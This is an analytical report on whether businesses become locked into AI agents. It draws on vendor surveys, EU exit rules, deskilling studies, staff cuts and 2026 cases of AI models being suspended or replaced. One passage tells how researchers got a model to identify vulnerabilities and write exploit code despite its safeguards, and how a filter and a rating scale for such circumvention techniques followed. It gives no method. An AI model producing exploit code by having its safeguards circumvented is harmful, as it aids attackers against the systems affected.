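Puffert describes a better historical case, the small coal wagons that British railways used until after the Second World War. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But coal mines owned many of the wagons, so the railways would have had to compensate them, and they would have saved little until they had replaced most of the wagons. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalized both the mines and the railways. Divided ownership caused the lock-in, because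 no single owner could both pay for the change and collect the savings. A similar problem arises when an AI agent's mistakes fall on customers, since the firm would pay to remove the agent and the customers would get much of the benefit.

### What IBM asked 1,000 executives

In a survey of 1,000 senior executives about their dependence on AI suppliers, 71% said it would be difficult to switch their main AI vendor or model today. The IBM Institute for Business Value and Oxford Economics conducted the survey between February and April 2026, and the institute published the results in *The calculus of AI sovereignty*. The executives were responsible for AI, data or technology at organizations in 16 geographies and 17 industries, with annual revenues or budgets from $260 million to $92 billion.

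Only 9% of respondents said they had an excellent understanding of their dependencies on AI vendors, models and infrastructure, though many of the others might call their understanding good.

IBM has a commercial interest in these answers because it sells mainframes and services for running AI across several suppliers, and the report recommends both. Difficulty is also a matter of opinion, so the more specific questions are more useful. Of the executives, 56% said moving core AI systems to another vendor would take at least six months, and 57% said replacing a core model would require them to take systems apart or rebuild them completely. Among those who had switched vendors or tried to in the previous two years, 75% found it hard.

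All of these questions are about vendors, so the answers don't show how hard it would be to go back to clerks. The question closest to being about AI itself was about a seven-day outage at the main vendor, which 81% said would have a severe or critical impact. That suggests many firms couldn't quickly find a way to do the work without the vendor. But an outage comes without warning, while a firm that planned to withdraw its agents could take months to prepare.

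Other surveys differ considerably on how much lock-in worries firms. Docker, which sells tools for building software that runs anywhere, reports that 76% of more than 800 developers and decision-makers were concerned about vendor lock-in. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey by VentureBeat in which only 16% of 169 respondents chose lock-in as their main concern about letting a model provider control their agents. In the same survey, 28% chose inflexibility across models and tools, which is arguably the same concern.

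### How freely firms change suppliers

Many firms pay more than one AI supplier. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports payment data from businesses that use Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills. In October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, about half of those that paid for AI. New suppliers can also gain customers quickly. The share paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points in one month, to 6.3%.

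Developers often use several models in one product. In Docker's survey, 46% of respondents used between four and six models in their agents, and only 2% relied on one. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that using several models at once was already common among apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Some companies have switched providers completely. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek's much cheaper open-weight models (*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, 2026).

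A company that pays two suppliers may still be unable to replace one with the other. It might use one model to write software and another to handle refunds, and have no tests for either model on the other's task. The main reason IBM's executives gave for having several vendors was that different parts of the organization had made their own choices. They ranked deliberately keeping their options open last.

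Market shares have changed quickly too. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), Anthropic's share of what companies spend on direct access to models rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo, which invests in Anthropic, also estimates that total spending on deploying AI grew more than fivefold over the same period. If spending on model access grew at that rate, Google's revenue from it more than doubled even though its share fell. The shares could therefore have changed this much without any customers leaving Google.

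Only 11% of enterprise teams had changed model providers in the previous year, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Firms tend to add suppliers instead of replacing them. That could be because switching providers is hard, or because their current suppliers keep releasing better models.

The difficulty of switching also depends on what a firm has built. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) predicts that lock-in will persist where a product depends on the features of one model, and fade where software can send each request to any of several suppliers' models. In *Do You Own Your Enterprise Cortex?*, Arnoldsen, Lesser and colleagues (2026) advise companies to keep their business rules and records in a layer of their own, separate from any model. They work for Boston Consulting Group, which sells this kind of advice.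 They also suggest watching for teams that can no longer explain a decision because they rely on the model's reasoning, a warning sign that is relevant to technology lock-in as well.

Vendor lock-in looks real but moderate. Changing suppliers can take months, but firms do it, and the Pentagon has changed models. None of this evidence measures what it costs a firm to stop using AI.

### European rules on leaving a supplier

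The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, aims to make it easier for banks, insurers and other financial firms to leave a technology supplier. A firm that buys an information technology service for a critical or important function must have a documented exit plan and test it. The plan must identify alternatives and show how the firm would move the service and its data to another provider, or bring them in-house, without disrupting its business. The supplier's contract must also provide for a transition period.

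DORA doesn't mention AI agents, but its definition of a technology service is broad enough to include an agent that a vendor runs for a bank. Whether the bank needs an exit plan depends on what the agent does. The bank would probably need one for an agent that approves payments, but probably not for one that answers employees' questions about holidays. The online shop isn't a financial firm, so DORA doesn't apply to it.

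Since September 2025, the Data Act has given customers in all industries the right to move from one cloud service to another, or to their own computers. A contract can't require more than two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days isn't technically feasible. From January 12, 2027, providers can't charge for switching, although they can still impose penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early.

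The Data Act doesn't name agents either, but many hosted agents should count as cloud services. Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from some of the rules. The shop could take its refund records and other data with it, but the vendor could keep its own intellectual property and trade secrets, which would normally include the model. The shop would also have to rewrite and retest its prompts itself. This is one reason the move may take longer than the provider's 30-day limit. The executives in IBM's survey estimated that moving their AI data would take 145 days on average.

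Both laws help a firm replace one AI agent with another much more than they help it stop using agents. A bank that goes back to clerks needs its data, so the right to export it is useful. But a bank could meet DORA's requirements with a plan to run a similar agent on its own computers, and neither law specifically requires a firm to keep people who can do the work. A regulator that wanted firms to remain able to stop using agents could ask for exit plans that work without AI.

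Making replacement cheaper can even keep a company from withdrawing its agent. Suppose the retailer's agent is certain to lose $2.5 million a year, and another vendor's agent would lose $1.5 million a year. If changing vendors costs $2 million, replacement costs $6.5 million over three years, so the retailer pays $6 million to go back to clerks. If the Data Act reduces the cost of changing vendors to $1 million, replacement costs $5.5 million, and the retailer installs the other agent, which saves it $500,000 but still does worse than clerks.

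## Loss of staff and skill

The fourth premise of the lock-in argument is that an AI agent gets more expensive to drop the longer a firm uses it, because the people who did the work forget how to do it or leave. For example, if the retailer's cost of going back to clerks rose from $6 million to $9 million, the retailer would put up with losses of $3 million a year instead of $2 million. Whether and how fast this cost grows depends on what the firm has lost.

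### Four losses

Deskilling means that a person loses an ability, or never acquires it, because a machine does the work. A clerk who used to judge refund requests may get worse at it after a year of watching an agent do it, and a clerk who joined after the agent arrived may never have learned how.

The shop as a whole can also lose know-how when staff stop practicing or the people who hold it leave (organizational forgetting). For example, only one clerk may have known which courier always disputes damage claims. If no shop hires beginners any more, nobody trains the people a shop would need to hire.

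The table gives rough guesses at how long each loss would take to reverse in a small refund department and in a team that maintains complicated software.

| What is lost | What restores it | Refund desk | Software team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced people's ability | Practice | Days or weeks | Weeks or months |
| Newcomers' chance to learn | Training by someone who knows the work | Weeks | A year or more |
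| The organization's know-how | Rehiring former staff, or working it out again | Months | A year or more |
| The supply of trained recruits | Jobs for beginners across the industry | Months | Five years or more |

The losses also compound, because new clerks learn more slowly when nobody who knows the work is left to teach them.

### Experienced people who work without AI again

The best-known evidence that experts lose ability after working with AI comes from bowel examinations in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four clinics that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021. The clinics switched the system on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Before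 the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI.

Something other than lost skill may explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, and the clinics gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were therefore seeing different patients and may have been more rushed. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex didn't remove the fall, but Budzyń and colleagues couldn't adjust for factors the clinics hadn't recorded, such as how long the doctors spent looking.

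Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a smaller share than before it was introduced. Either they had lost more skill than the AI made up for, or these patients had fewer adenomas. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

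*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate after the AI period was no better than before it.

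AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it and had no clear effect on either group after it was removed. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed could have been anywhere from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. But the Polish estimate of 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma is outside that range. The result for the less experienced doctors is less certain because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

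*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) provides weaker evidence from hospital staff who plan radiotherapy. Some said they had become slower at planning by hand after six months with an AI planner, and one doctor had started doing a plan a week without it to stay in practice.

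All these people still did most of the job themselves. The doctors steered the instrument and looked at the screen in every examination. A clerk whose shop uses an agent to handle refunds may not see a complaint for months, so the Norwegian result is more reassuring about AI that assists people than about agents that take over their work.

### People who learn with AI

There is stronger evidence that people learn less from work they hand over to AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill needed to check an AI's work.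 The AI group also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

Scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who let it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, the ones who asked about concepts may simply have been better programmers.

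The tasks lasted 35 minutes at most, Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as possible, and the quiz came straight afterwards. The trial therefore can't show what a programmer would know after a year of using AI at work.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe, some with a real coding agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent's users built better games but did much worse on questions about their own code. When they had to add features without the agent, they did little better than the chatbot group, despite starting from better code. With the agent, students with weak programming backgrounds produced code as accurate as that of strong ones, so a manager who judged new hires by their output couldn't have told which of them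 understood it.

Some experiments find a gain in skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 people took a supervised test. Access to an AI assistant beforehand raised their unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Other trials, with 1,222 participants in total, found a loss of about 0.42 standard deviations. How people used the AI may explain the difference, since the gain came mostly from people who asked for explanations and the loss mostly from people who asked for solutions. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, though the study included only six doctors.

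The evidence from work closest to a refund desk's is also encouraging. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support staff whose software suggested replies. When the software broke down, staff who had been using it still worked faster than before they had it, apparently because they had learned from the suggestions. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that an AI assistant helped the lowest-rated staff most, but left long-run deskilling to later research.

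In both companies, however, staff still dealt with the customers. A new clerk can learn from a suggested reply to a complaint, but not from a complaint that an AI agent settled overnight.

### What an organization forgets

A company can lose shared knowledge of its work even while individual employees keep their skills. In the November 2026 survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, developers reported finding and fixing bugs about as often with AI as without it. But they also reported talking problems through with colleagues less and reviewing less of each other's code, two of the ways know-how spreads through a team.

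The classic measurement of organizational forgetting is the economist Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), which used Lockheed's labor records for each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners the company built between 1970 and 1984. At first the workers got steadily faster, and the 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had taken. The hours then rose to a second peak around the 181st plane, in March 1980.

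Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. An aircraft maker that lays off workers in a slump often can't rehire them and has to train new ones. A union agreement made this worse by letting senior workers take junior workers' jobs, so a single change could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work.

Benkard treated experience as a stock that leaks:

$$E_t = \delta E_{t-1} + q_{t-1}$$

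Here $E_t$ is the experience available in month $t$, counted in planes, $q_{t-1}$ is the number of planes built the month before, and $\delta$ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If Lockheed lost no experience, $\delta$ would be 1. Benkard estimated it at 0.96, so 61% of the company's experience survived a year. At that rate, half is gone after 17 months.

Doubling experience cut the hours per plane by 35% to 40%. Based on the two estimates together, a factory that stood idle for a year would need roughly 40% more labor per plane when it restarted.

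Benkard also tried other explanations, including a 1977 strike and changes in the production rate, but none fitted the whole record. Allowing for forgetting cut the squared errors of the standard learning model by more than three quarters. Only about 70% of the know-how carried over from one version of the TriStar to another with a slightly shorter fuselage.

The 61% doesn't apply to an office. An aircraft worker could spend four weeks on one assembly and might not repeat the task for a long time, while a refund clerk decides perhaps 50 cases a day and would soon regain the skill. Benkard's data also can't separate people who forgot from people who left.

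Some organizations keep their know-how in procedures, where it is safer than in people's heads. Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson (2013) studied a car factory that added a second shift some weeks after the first had begun building a new model. The second shift started with about as few defects per car as the first had reached by then. The factory had built the first shift's lessons into its procedures. A company that records how it settled awkward cases should likewise lose less know-how when its clerks leave.

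*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish IT company with almost 1,000 employees. For more than ten years, specialized software had handled the accounts for its fixed assets, such as equipment that loses value over time. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left the accountants to do much of this work by hand. They discovered that they had lost some of their expertise, worried about making mistakes and had to relearn the calculations.

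The software was ordinary automation, not modern AI, and only two of the employees in the first round of interviews worked directly on these accounts, so this is more a well-documented account than a measurement. It does suggest that the loss is real and that a company can recover from it, but this company discovered the loss only after it had made the change. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later study of an accounting firm, found that neither workers nor managers had noticed their skills eroding. A shop that plans to go back to clerks may therefore underestimate the cost.

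### Rare cases and missing practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the parts they understand and leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate, along with the duty to take over when the machine fails. But people lose skills they don't use, and they have to take over in unusual conditions that call for more skill than normal. Someone who has only been watching a screen also has to find out what state the process is in, which they would already know if they had been controlling it.

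Bainbridge concluded that the automatic systems that need human intervention least often may need the most spending on training. She also noted that the people who monitored the first automated plants had learned to do the work by hand, but their successors would not have.

Office work fits this picture only in part. Suppose ten clerks handle the shop's 10,000 monthly requests, of which 1,000 are awkward, so each clerk sees 100 awkward ones. An agent takes over the 9,000 routine requests and the shop keeps two clerks. Each now sees 500 awkward cases a month and gets much more practice at them. The clerks face Bainbridge's problem later, when the agent has improved enough to hand over only 20 cases a month. A new clerk faces it immediately, because they have to start on the awkward cases without having learned on the easy ones.

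*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues similarly that whole firms can keep up their output with AI while losing the ability to recover when something new goes wrong. The paper relies more on reasoning than on measurement, though, and the evidence from companies that have cut staff is mixed.

### Companies that cut staff

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its cuts fastest. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologized, admitted that it still needed the jobs and gave the 45 people the choice of staying. Evidently the bot hadn't taken over their work. Because the bank reversed the decision within about a month, it never had to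 rebuild anything.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. It had already stopped hiring, and its own workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, largely because it didn't replace people who left. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the AI assistant but began recruiting people for customer service again, starting with a pilot of two.

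AI can't account for all of the fall in Klarna's headcount, since the company laid off about 10% of its staff in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Most of its customer-service agents worked for outside contractors. Klarna could easily buy their skill back because the contractors' other clients were still paying people to use it. If those clients had all switched to AI at the same time, the skill would have been harder to recover.

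Salesforce cut far more jobs and has restored none of them. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) quotes his explanation that he needed "less heads". AI agents had handled 1.5 million customer queries and people had handled about as many, with nearly identical satisfaction scores.

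Weeks earlier, however, Benioff had told Fortune (2025) that support costs were down by 17%, and had complained of other executives' "scary narratives" about big AI layoffs. A 44% cut in staff should save more than 17%, unless many of the cuts came later or the agents cost much of what the cuts saved. KTVU's *Salesforce cut 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO Marc Benioff says* reports a company statement that Salesforce had decided not to refill support jobs and had moved hundreds of people to other departments. Those people are still on the payroll and could presumably help if Salesforce wanted to reverse the change.

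Salesforce does not seem to want to move away from AI agents. In June 2026 it agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, a company that makes customer-service agents (Salesforce, 2026). It has also kept cutting jobs. *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* notes that the company's official filings for the August cuts don't mention AI, although its chief executive, Marc Benioff, attributes the cuts to AI (Stan, 2026).

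Block also gave AI as the reason when it cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. But even after the cut, it was larger than before the pandemic. Its annual report lists 3,835 full-time employees at the end of 2019, when it was still called Square. If Block had simply hired too many people, it lost less know-how than one would expect from the number of layoffs and will have less reason to rehire.

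The two companies that reversed course had either waited only a month or needed few people back. Neither case tests the premise, which concerns a company that dismisses thousands of people, waits two years and then finds it needs them.

### The supply of future experts

A company can rehire only if someone is still training the people it wants. That makes entry-level jobs important, and the 2026 evidence on them is mixed.

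The most worrying figures come from payroll records studied by three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites an earlier edition of their study, which found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 20% from its peak in late 2022. In the August 2026 edition, *No Widespread Displacement*, employment of that age group in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

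Since late 2022, companies in France have cut permanent hiring of young people more in AI-exposed occupations than in others, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026). Total employment in those occupations has not visibly fallen. This is bad for the supply of experts because fewer beginners are joining the people who already know the work.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian employers had also cut youth hiring in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests an economy-wide cause. The American comparison with less exposed workers partly controls for such a cause. But software companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, which could hurt young developers most even without AI.

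Students may already be reacting. *Vibe Coding* reports that enrollment in computing degrees at four-year US colleges fell by 8.1% in the 2025–26 academic year, the steepest fall in any field. Someone who chose another subject in 2025 won't graduate as a programmer in 2029, even if companies resume hiring beginners. A refund desk doesn't have this problem, because an intelligent adult can learn to judge claims about cracked kettles in a few weeks. The fourth premise is much weaker for customer service, where companies have made many of their most publicized cuts, than for software.

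### When it makes sense to let a skill go

Few companies keep anyone who can calculate the payroll by hand in case the software fails, and this is generally considered reasonable. Maintaining every old skill would use up much of what automation saves. Esko Penttinen, who worked on both of the Finnish studies, agrees in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that firms have to let obsolete skills go to benefit from the technology. He sees a problem where workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand. If the shop's agent decides refunds and a clerk still signs them off, the clerk's skill isn't obsolete, even if the clerk rarely overrules the agent.

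Payroll software is also more predictable than an AI agent. It does the same calculation every month, and a company that loses one program can buy another that does the same. It is still unclear whether agents will become that dependable, but they are improving, and a company with a better agent has fewer reasons to return the work to people. The best reply to the fourth premise is probably that a company that can't do without its agent has little to worry about if the agent works and another supplier can replace it.

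The reply covers only failures that better models will fix. The shop still needs people who have kept in practice if the agent is unavailable, if its price rises along with its competitors', or if the shop has to stop using AI for a reason unrelated to how well it handles refunds.

### How pilots keep in practice, and what it costs

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades, since autopilots fly most of a normal flight. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators listed the pilots' lack of any training in manual flying at high altitude as one of the causes.

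Practice has to cover the thinking a job requires as well as its routine steps. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, even when they seldom flew manually, but their thinking skills had declined more. Many had trouble keeping track of where they were without the map display, working out what to do next or noticing that an instrument had failed. Similarly, a clerk who only approves an agent's refunds may remember the policy and how to use the payment system but lose the habit of looking for inconsistencies in a complaint.

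Since 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to practice flying by hand in a simulator, including departures, arrivals and flight without reliable airspeed readings. The aviation regulator also encourages airlines to let pilots fly manually on ordinary flights when the workload is low. Airlines have to pay for the simulator, the instructor and the pilots' time, while manual flying on an ordinary flight adds little expense but gives the crew more work.

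The shop could copy this by having one clerk decide a random tenth of its requests without the agent. Choosing them at random would include awkward cases. The clerk costs $7.00 per request, including mistakes, against $3.50 for the agent with a reviewer, so 1,000 requests a month would cost an extra $42,000 a year. One clerk couldn't handle all 10,000 monthly requests if the agent failed, but could train others to handle them.

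Suppose having that clerk would save the shop $200,000 if it ever had to stop using the agent. The practice is worth its $42,000 a year if the chance of having to stop is more than 21% a year. If better agents reduce the chance to 10%, a shop that looks only at its expected costs will end the practice and lose the skill. A firm therefore gains less from staying ready for an agent's failure as the agent becomes more reliable, which is the reverse of Bainbridge's conclusion.

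Worker turnover gives a firm another reason to spend too little on practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models how a profit-maximizing firm chooses which workers to keep in practice, given that the skill is also valuable to the workers in the job market. A clerk who can still judge refunds unaided may take that ability to a competitor, which then benefits from practice the shop paid for. Pilots change employers too, but the training rules apply to every US airline, so none can undercut the others by skipping the training.

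## Cases in which deployed AI was taken out of use

A shop that pays a clerk to stay in practice at handling refunds is preparing to lose its AI agent, which may happen for reasons unrelated to refunds. Several organizations lost AI systems this way in 2026. The US government made Anthropic switch off its two best models, the Pentagon dropped Claude after a dispute over how the military could use it, and ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on the same September morning.

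In these cases, something outside the users' control took the AI away, which makes them natural experiments in how users cope without it. They are better evidence of lock-in than a company's decision to drop its own agent. Companies usually keep an agent if removing it would be ruinous, so most voluntary removals are ones that do the company little harm. The relevant facts in each case are how long the system had been in use, who ordered the removal, how long the removal took, what took over the work and what the users lost.

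### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, Anthropic received a US government order that, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

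When the US ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to its top models, the company turned both off for everyone that night because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, reports that by several accounts the order was the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work and that every other model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is correct, the order denied customers the product, but attackers could still get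 the same capability from other models.

Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, more than 100 of them according to 9to5Mac. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day on the company's own services, and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, puts the interruption at 19 days, which fits the dates, while Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds it down to two weeks.

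Customers got back a slightly different product. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When the filter blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice. This is a small nuisance for a programmer who sees the notice, but an agent working overnight may have nobody watching, so the weaker model could do some steps of a long task without anyone at the company realizing it until later.

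The price changed too. Subscribers on several plans could use up to half their weekly usage limits on Fable 5 until July 7, and after that they had to buy usage credits to keep using it. Some users complained within days that the restored model performed worse.

### What the suspension cost businesses

Few if any business customers have described publicly what they lost in those 19 days. Most probably lost little they had come to rely on. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, noted that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available. A company that had moved its agent to Fable 5 on June 9 had been running it on another model the day before, and presumably still had the old prompts and test results. If its software specified Fable 5 by name, someone had to switch it to another model, which is much less work than rebuilding a department.

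The shop would have had a far harder time if every capable model had become unavailable at once. It receives 10,000 refund requests a month, so about 6,300 would have arrived in 19 days. One clerk making 50 decisions a day would have needed 127 working days to handle them. The shop would have needed roughly the ten clerks it employed before it had an agent, all by Monday.

The suspension is therefore good evidence that a developer can quickly withdraw a widely used model. Within hours of receiving a letter, Anthropic cut off a model that it described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But the case is weak evidence about lock-in, because three days is too short for companies to dismiss staff, forget procedures or build much that works only with one model. A similar order against a model that companies had used for two years would be a much better test.

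Anthropic's partners in defensive cybersecurity may have lost more. They had Mythos 5 because it was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Opus 4.8 was a poor substitute. US organizations on the government's list had to wait two weeks. On June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners in the US and abroad.

The dispute also showed how hard it is to decide when to remove a model. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can yet make a model that resists every attempt to get around its safeguards. It has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating the techniques used in such attempts. The criteria are how much a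 technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are correct. Such a scale would help a company that depends on a model predict which discoveries would make it lose access.

### The Pentagon's replacement of Claude

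The US Department of Defense had used Claude for much longer. Anthropic, Amazon and the data-analysis company Palantir began offering it to US defense and intelligence agencies in November 2024. It became part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, where it helped the military sort and analyze intelligence.

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the department insisted on being able to use defense software for "all lawful purposes". In February 2026, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and it planned to remove the company's products by the end of August. Anthropic challenged the designation, but a court ruled against it in September (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

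The Defense Department missed its own deadline for moving work off Claude. On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) doesn't specify what the 90% measures. If it is a share of systems, the most important one could still have been running on Claude.

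On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The removal had taken a little over seven months, about five weeks longer than planned. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. Anthropic's products remained in at least some of the department's systems throughout the removal, although the department called the company a risk to national security.

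Accounts conflict on whether Maven had stopped using Claude. Michael said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources said that Claude was still in use there in late September. Michael had a reason to describe the change as quick and painless, since his department was defending it in court. The BBC's sources are unnamed, so readers can't check what they know. Both accounts could be right if Palantir had switched the main system but some users or functions still relied on Claude.

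This disagreement matters for the third premise. If Michael is right, the department moved its best-known use of Claude early and then spent the summer on smaller systems, which suggests that an organization that wants to can replace even a deeply embedded model in a few months. If the BBC's sources are right, the most embedded system was among the last to change, as one would expect if switching gets harder as dependence grows.

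### What the Pentagon gained and lost

The department switched to models from OpenAI, xAI and Google and never tried to return the work to analysts working without AI. The case therefore measures vendor lock-in but not technology lock-in.

Seven months is close to what companies expect for themselves. In IBM's survey, 56% of executives said moving their core AI systems to another vendor would take at least six months. The Pentagon's classified networks are slower to change than a company's systems, because new software needs security approval before anyone can use it. But the department also has a vast budget, can give orders to its contractors and doesn't lose customers to a rival while it rebuilds. A mid-sized retailer has simpler systems but far less money.

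Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. Nobody has published a test of the three on the same military work, and Michael was unlikely to say the replacements were worse. Still, a rival's newer models can easily outperform an older Claude, so a company that delays switching suppliers may avoid costs but also miss improvements.

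One unnamed official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that they can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, where users couldn't build agents or connect the models to an inbox. Putting Claude on that platform under the same restrictions wouldn't have closed the gap.

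Michael also said that, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, because any developer might fall behind. The department now plans to use several, which should make the next replacement faster. The plan will not improve analysts' ability to work without any model, and it depends on other suppliers' models being available when one is not.

### Three services down on one morning

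On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok went down for a few hours. The outage began at about 6:25 am Pacific time, which was mid-morning in New York and early afternoon in London. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, remarked that outages are common but that it was unusual for all three to go down at once.

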